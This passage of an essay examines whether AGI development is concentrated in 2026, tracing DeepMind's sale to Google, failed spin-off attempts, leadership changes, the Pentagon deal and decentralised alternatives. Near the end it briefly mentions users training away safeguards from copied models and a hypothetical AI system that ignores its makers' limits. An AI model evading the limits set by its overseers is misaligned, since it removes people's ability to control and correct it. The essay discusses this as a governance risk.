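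These losses don't prove that an independent DeepMind would have needed as much money, since Google's funding allowed it to spend so freely. It might have stayed smaller, but its early low costs couldn't have lasted. In a London lecture published as *The Future of AI* (2026), Hassabis recalled hiring world-class researchers for "like 50k a year" because nobody else in the city wanted them. After six or seven years, the big technology companies noticed and opened offices there.

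DeepMind eventually reported profits of £113 million for 2023 and £174 million for 2024 (DeepMind, 2025). These profits give little indication of whether it could have survived alone, because its income comes from other Alphabet companies that pay for its research.

Hassabis doesn't say that the company was failing. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he says that "in some ways we were sort of underselling", but that he cared about reaching AGI sooner and Google had enormous computing power. He turned down a higher offer from Facebook. By Mallaby's account, he had concluded that Mark Zuckerberg couldn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk also tried to buy the company. DeepMind wasn't desperate, since it could refuse a higher bid, and Hassabis seems to have chosen Google because its promise of computing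 power was the most credible.

According to the summary published with *The Future of AI*, he has since said that staying independent would have taken $7 billion of investment, and that nobody would have provided it in 2014. That is more than ten times the highest price reported for the sale. He was speaking with hindsight and defending his own decision, so the exact figure may be unreliable, but the losses in the table make it believable that DeepMind would have needed billions.

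OpenAI and Anthropic later raised billions without selling themselves outright, but that isn't good evidence that DeepMind could have done the same in January 2014, when it had no product and its main backer had lost interest. By the time the other two labs raised that money, investors had seen what the technology could do, partly thanks to DeepMind. Hassabis told Fortune that OpenAI's founders had watched AlphaGo, his lab's program, beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016 and "wanted a piece of that action".

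### Did control pass with the money?

DeepMind's founders tried to keep some control when they sold the company. They made Google agree to keep their technology out of military use. Hodson reported in 2019 that the two companies had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put any AGI that DeepMind built under a separate ethics board. On paper, then, the sale did not give Google full control over DeepMind's AGI.

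The outside oversight went wrong almost at once. Mallaby describes a 2015 meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting and afterwards backed the founding of OpenAI as a competitor. Hassabis felt double-crossed. As the episode showed, outsiders who know enough to supervise an AI lab may also want to start one, which is a practical difficulty with such boards.

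Hassabis and Suleyman then tried to get DeepMind out of Google, under the code name Project Mario. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing on Mallaby's book, says they got Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-off, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. Google owned all of DeepMind, so the spin-off needed its consent. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called off the talks on giving DeepMind more autonomy.

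Even with Google's consent, the money would have been a problem. At DeepMind's 2018 rate of loss, Hoffman's pledge would have lasted less than two years:

$1 billion ÷ $572 million a year = 1.7 years

An independent DeepMind would therefore have needed Google or another rich backer again quite soon. This is probably the best evidence in the company's history for Sheikh's view, because its founders wanted more independence and had a billion-dollar pledge and good lawyers, but still couldn't leave Google.

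The 2023 merger is harder to classify. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis told staff that their lab would merge with Google Brain, the AI group inside Google Research. He told Fortune the reason was that modern AI needed so much computing power that even Google didn't have enough for two leading projects. DeepMind stopped being a separate lab, but Hassabis took charge of the combined group and so gained authority over much of Google's own AI. The group's main job became Gemini, and he called the group the "engine room" of Google. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* reports that he speaks to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, every day.

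Hassabis gave up that job in August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and keep running the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations. He is a senior vice president and reports to Pichai. Nobody now has the title of DeepMind chief executive.

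People disagree about what the change means. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, treats it as a transfer of power from London. Three DeepMind engineers said much the same to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, and one called it a "small step" in a trend already under way. Google disputes this. Its spokesperson said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Hassabis wrote that he wanted time for the big picture. That may be true, but the chain of command is now shorter. Four months before the change, Fortune (2026) had reported that Hassabis thought AI leadership should be dispersed and that London appealed to him because it wasn't in America.

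The weapons question is a better test of control than job titles, because what Google later wanted conflicted with a condition DeepMind's founders had set. In February 2025 Google removed from its published AI principles a commitment not to build AI for weapons. In April 2026 it signed a deal that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Nolan reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider. Google kept the deal, although the safety researcher Alex Turner resigned and London staff began a union drive.

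This supports Sheikh's worry about corporate control, though ownership by Big Tech can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI, which no large technology firm owns, signed a similar deal. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. An independent lab can refuse a deal that an owner would have accepted, but its leaders may also accept it, and a government can penalize the lab for refusing.

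### What Google's money paid for

Google's defenders can point to AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Biologists had worked on the problem for fifty years. DeepMind predicted the structures of all 200 million proteins known to science and gave them away in a public database, which more than 3 million researchers have used. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a Nobel prize for the work in 2024.

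Hassabis calls AlphaFold the best example of what Google's resources and patience made possible. Axios argues more broadly that Google's cash let DeepMind's scientists pursue long-term research without worrying much about revenue. OpenAI, by contrast, was testing advertisements and projecting a loss of $14 billion for 2026. An independent DeepMind might have had to sell a product years earlier, and protein folding would have been hard to justify to Thiel's partners, who kept asking for one.

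This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the sale was a mistake, but it doesn't answer the complaint about control, because a generous owner can stop being generous. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to found a company called Discovery Loop. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes him telling the New York Times that at the new company "we might make decisions that are not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". After 27 years at Google, he evidently thought that a public company limited what he could do.

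### Is AGI development concentrated in 2026?

The answer depends on whether the question is about ownership, funding or control. Alphabet owns DeepMind outright, but a company can also fund a lab or supply its computers without owning it. Control means the power to decide what a lab builds and who may use it.

| Lab | Ownership | Money and computing power | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet | Its head reports to Pichai |
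| OpenAI | Separate company, with Microsoft as a large shareholder | Investors, customers and rented data centres | Its own board |
| Anthropic | Separate company, with stakes held by Amazon and Google | Investors, customers, and chips rented from Amazon and Google | Its own board |
| Discovery Loop | Separate company, with Google as an investor | Venture capital, plus Google's cloud | Its own management |

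Sheikh's lesson holds up best on funding. All the independent American labs in the table have the sort of corporate backer he thinks is necessary to train a large model. The sums involved have also grown greatly. The Next Web reports that Alphabet's capital expenditure was $91.4 billion in 2025 and that the company expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. Some of this spending supports Google's search engine and cloud customers, so it isn't the cost of an AGI project. Still, the 2025 figure is more than six times OpenAI's projected loss for 2026.

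A supplier has less control over a lab than an owner does, but a firm that rents out scarce chips can still raise its prices or serve its own lab first. Anthropic has some protection because it uses more than one supplier, and those suppliers also want its business. Google's investment has not stopped Anthropic from competing with Gemini or from hiring Jumper away from DeepMind in June 2026.

The largest budgets haven't guaranteed the best models either. In August 2026 the head of the testing firm Artificial Analysis told Nolan that Google's strongest released model was behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. DeepMind engineers blamed this on putting too little effort into coding the year before. But Google's size gives it an advantage that a ranking of models doesn't measure. The head of Artificial Analysis thought the company could still do very well overall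 because it also has its own chips, cloud service and applications, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on having the best model.

Chinese open-weight models are stronger evidence against concentration. Anyone can download their trained parameters and run or modify the models, and the developers can't take back the copies. The best are only months behind the leading American models. But downloading a model doesn't give people the ability to train the next one. They depend on the developers to keep releasing new ones, and some of these developers, such as Alibaba, are themselves very large companies.

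New labs keep appearing too. Semafor reports that venture capital firms routinely fund start-ups just because their founders come from DeepMind or Google Brain, a great change from 2010. Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind vice president, joined Dean at Discovery Loop. Axios reports that Khosla Ventures and Radical Ventures are its lead investors and that Google is also providing money and computing power. So researchers can leave Big Tech quite easily, but Big Tech often funds their new labs.

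Ownership is less concentrated than Sheikh suggests, and control is spread over perhaps half a dozen organisations. Funding and computing power are much more concentrated. Even a lab outside Big Tech can end up in a large company. Musk, who tried to buy DeepMind because he feared what Google might do with it, has since merged his own lab, xAI, into SpaceX.

### The case for scale and the case against it

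The strongest argument for leaving AGI to large firms is that computing power is most effective when concentrated. If Google couldn't supply two leading projects in 2023, dividing the same machines among a hundred groups would have left each with far too little. A large firm can also absorb years of failed experiments, design its own chips and release a new model to a billion users. Around 2019, by Mallaby's account, DeepMind underestimated what sheer size could do and fell behind OpenAI for a while.

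Goertzel, of SingularityNET, rejects the premise that AGI must come from one huge training run. His design, called Hyperon, combines neural networks with logical reasoning and programs that evolve, all working on a shared store of knowledge. He thinks many different parties could own and run these components. If he is right, the large firms' advantage in computing power matters less. But the most capable systems of 2026 came from large-scale training, and Hyperon has produced nothing comparable, so for now the evidence supports the large-scale approach.

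Goertzel also makes a political argument that doesn't depend on his design. He expects a company to direct an AGI towards profit and a government to direct it towards military power. He hopes an AGI that many people build and govern together would serve wider interests. Google's change of mind about weapons is a fair example of what worries him.

### Would spreading AGI make it less safe?

Hassabis shares some of this concern. In *The Future of AI* he said it would be a bad outcome for society if only a "handful of companies" benefited. But he also worries about rogue actors using general-purpose tools for harm, and said biological risks were worse than the cyberattacks people were already discussing. He called open source generally good but said nobody knows how to restrict its bad uses.

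Part of the difficulty is that copied models are hard to control. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Once people have copied the model, nobody can reliably do any of this, and users can train away its safeguards. A decentralised network that no single party can switch off has the same weakness, though its supporters usually present it as a strength.

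Competition adds another danger. Hassabis once hoped that the best scientists would build AGI together in a single project, rather like the Manhattan Project. They could then stop to examine a dangerous system without fearing that a rival would overtake them. The founding of OpenAI ended that hope, and Mallaby writes that the incentives for gradual progress "crumbled" once ChatGPT became popular. A joint pause would be even harder to arrange among thousands of developers in a decentralised system.

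Concentration also has safety problems, however. Sheikh worries that mistakes would stay hidden, and nobody could stop the few executives who controlled the only AGI from misusing it. Goertzel's answer helps against an abusive owner but not a malicious user. Neither arrangement deals with a system that ignores its makers' limits, which would be dangerous whoever owned it.

Public supervision would address some of this without giving everyone the model. Hassabis wants international standards for the most capable systems. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who spoke alongside him at *The Future of AI*, proposes an independent international agency that would include companies, governments and civil society. If governments gave it legal powers, the agency could force a lab to open its systems to inspection, which DeepMind's safety board never could. Hall admitted that someone would have to pay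 for the agency, and Hassabis thought the United Nations was too weak to run it.
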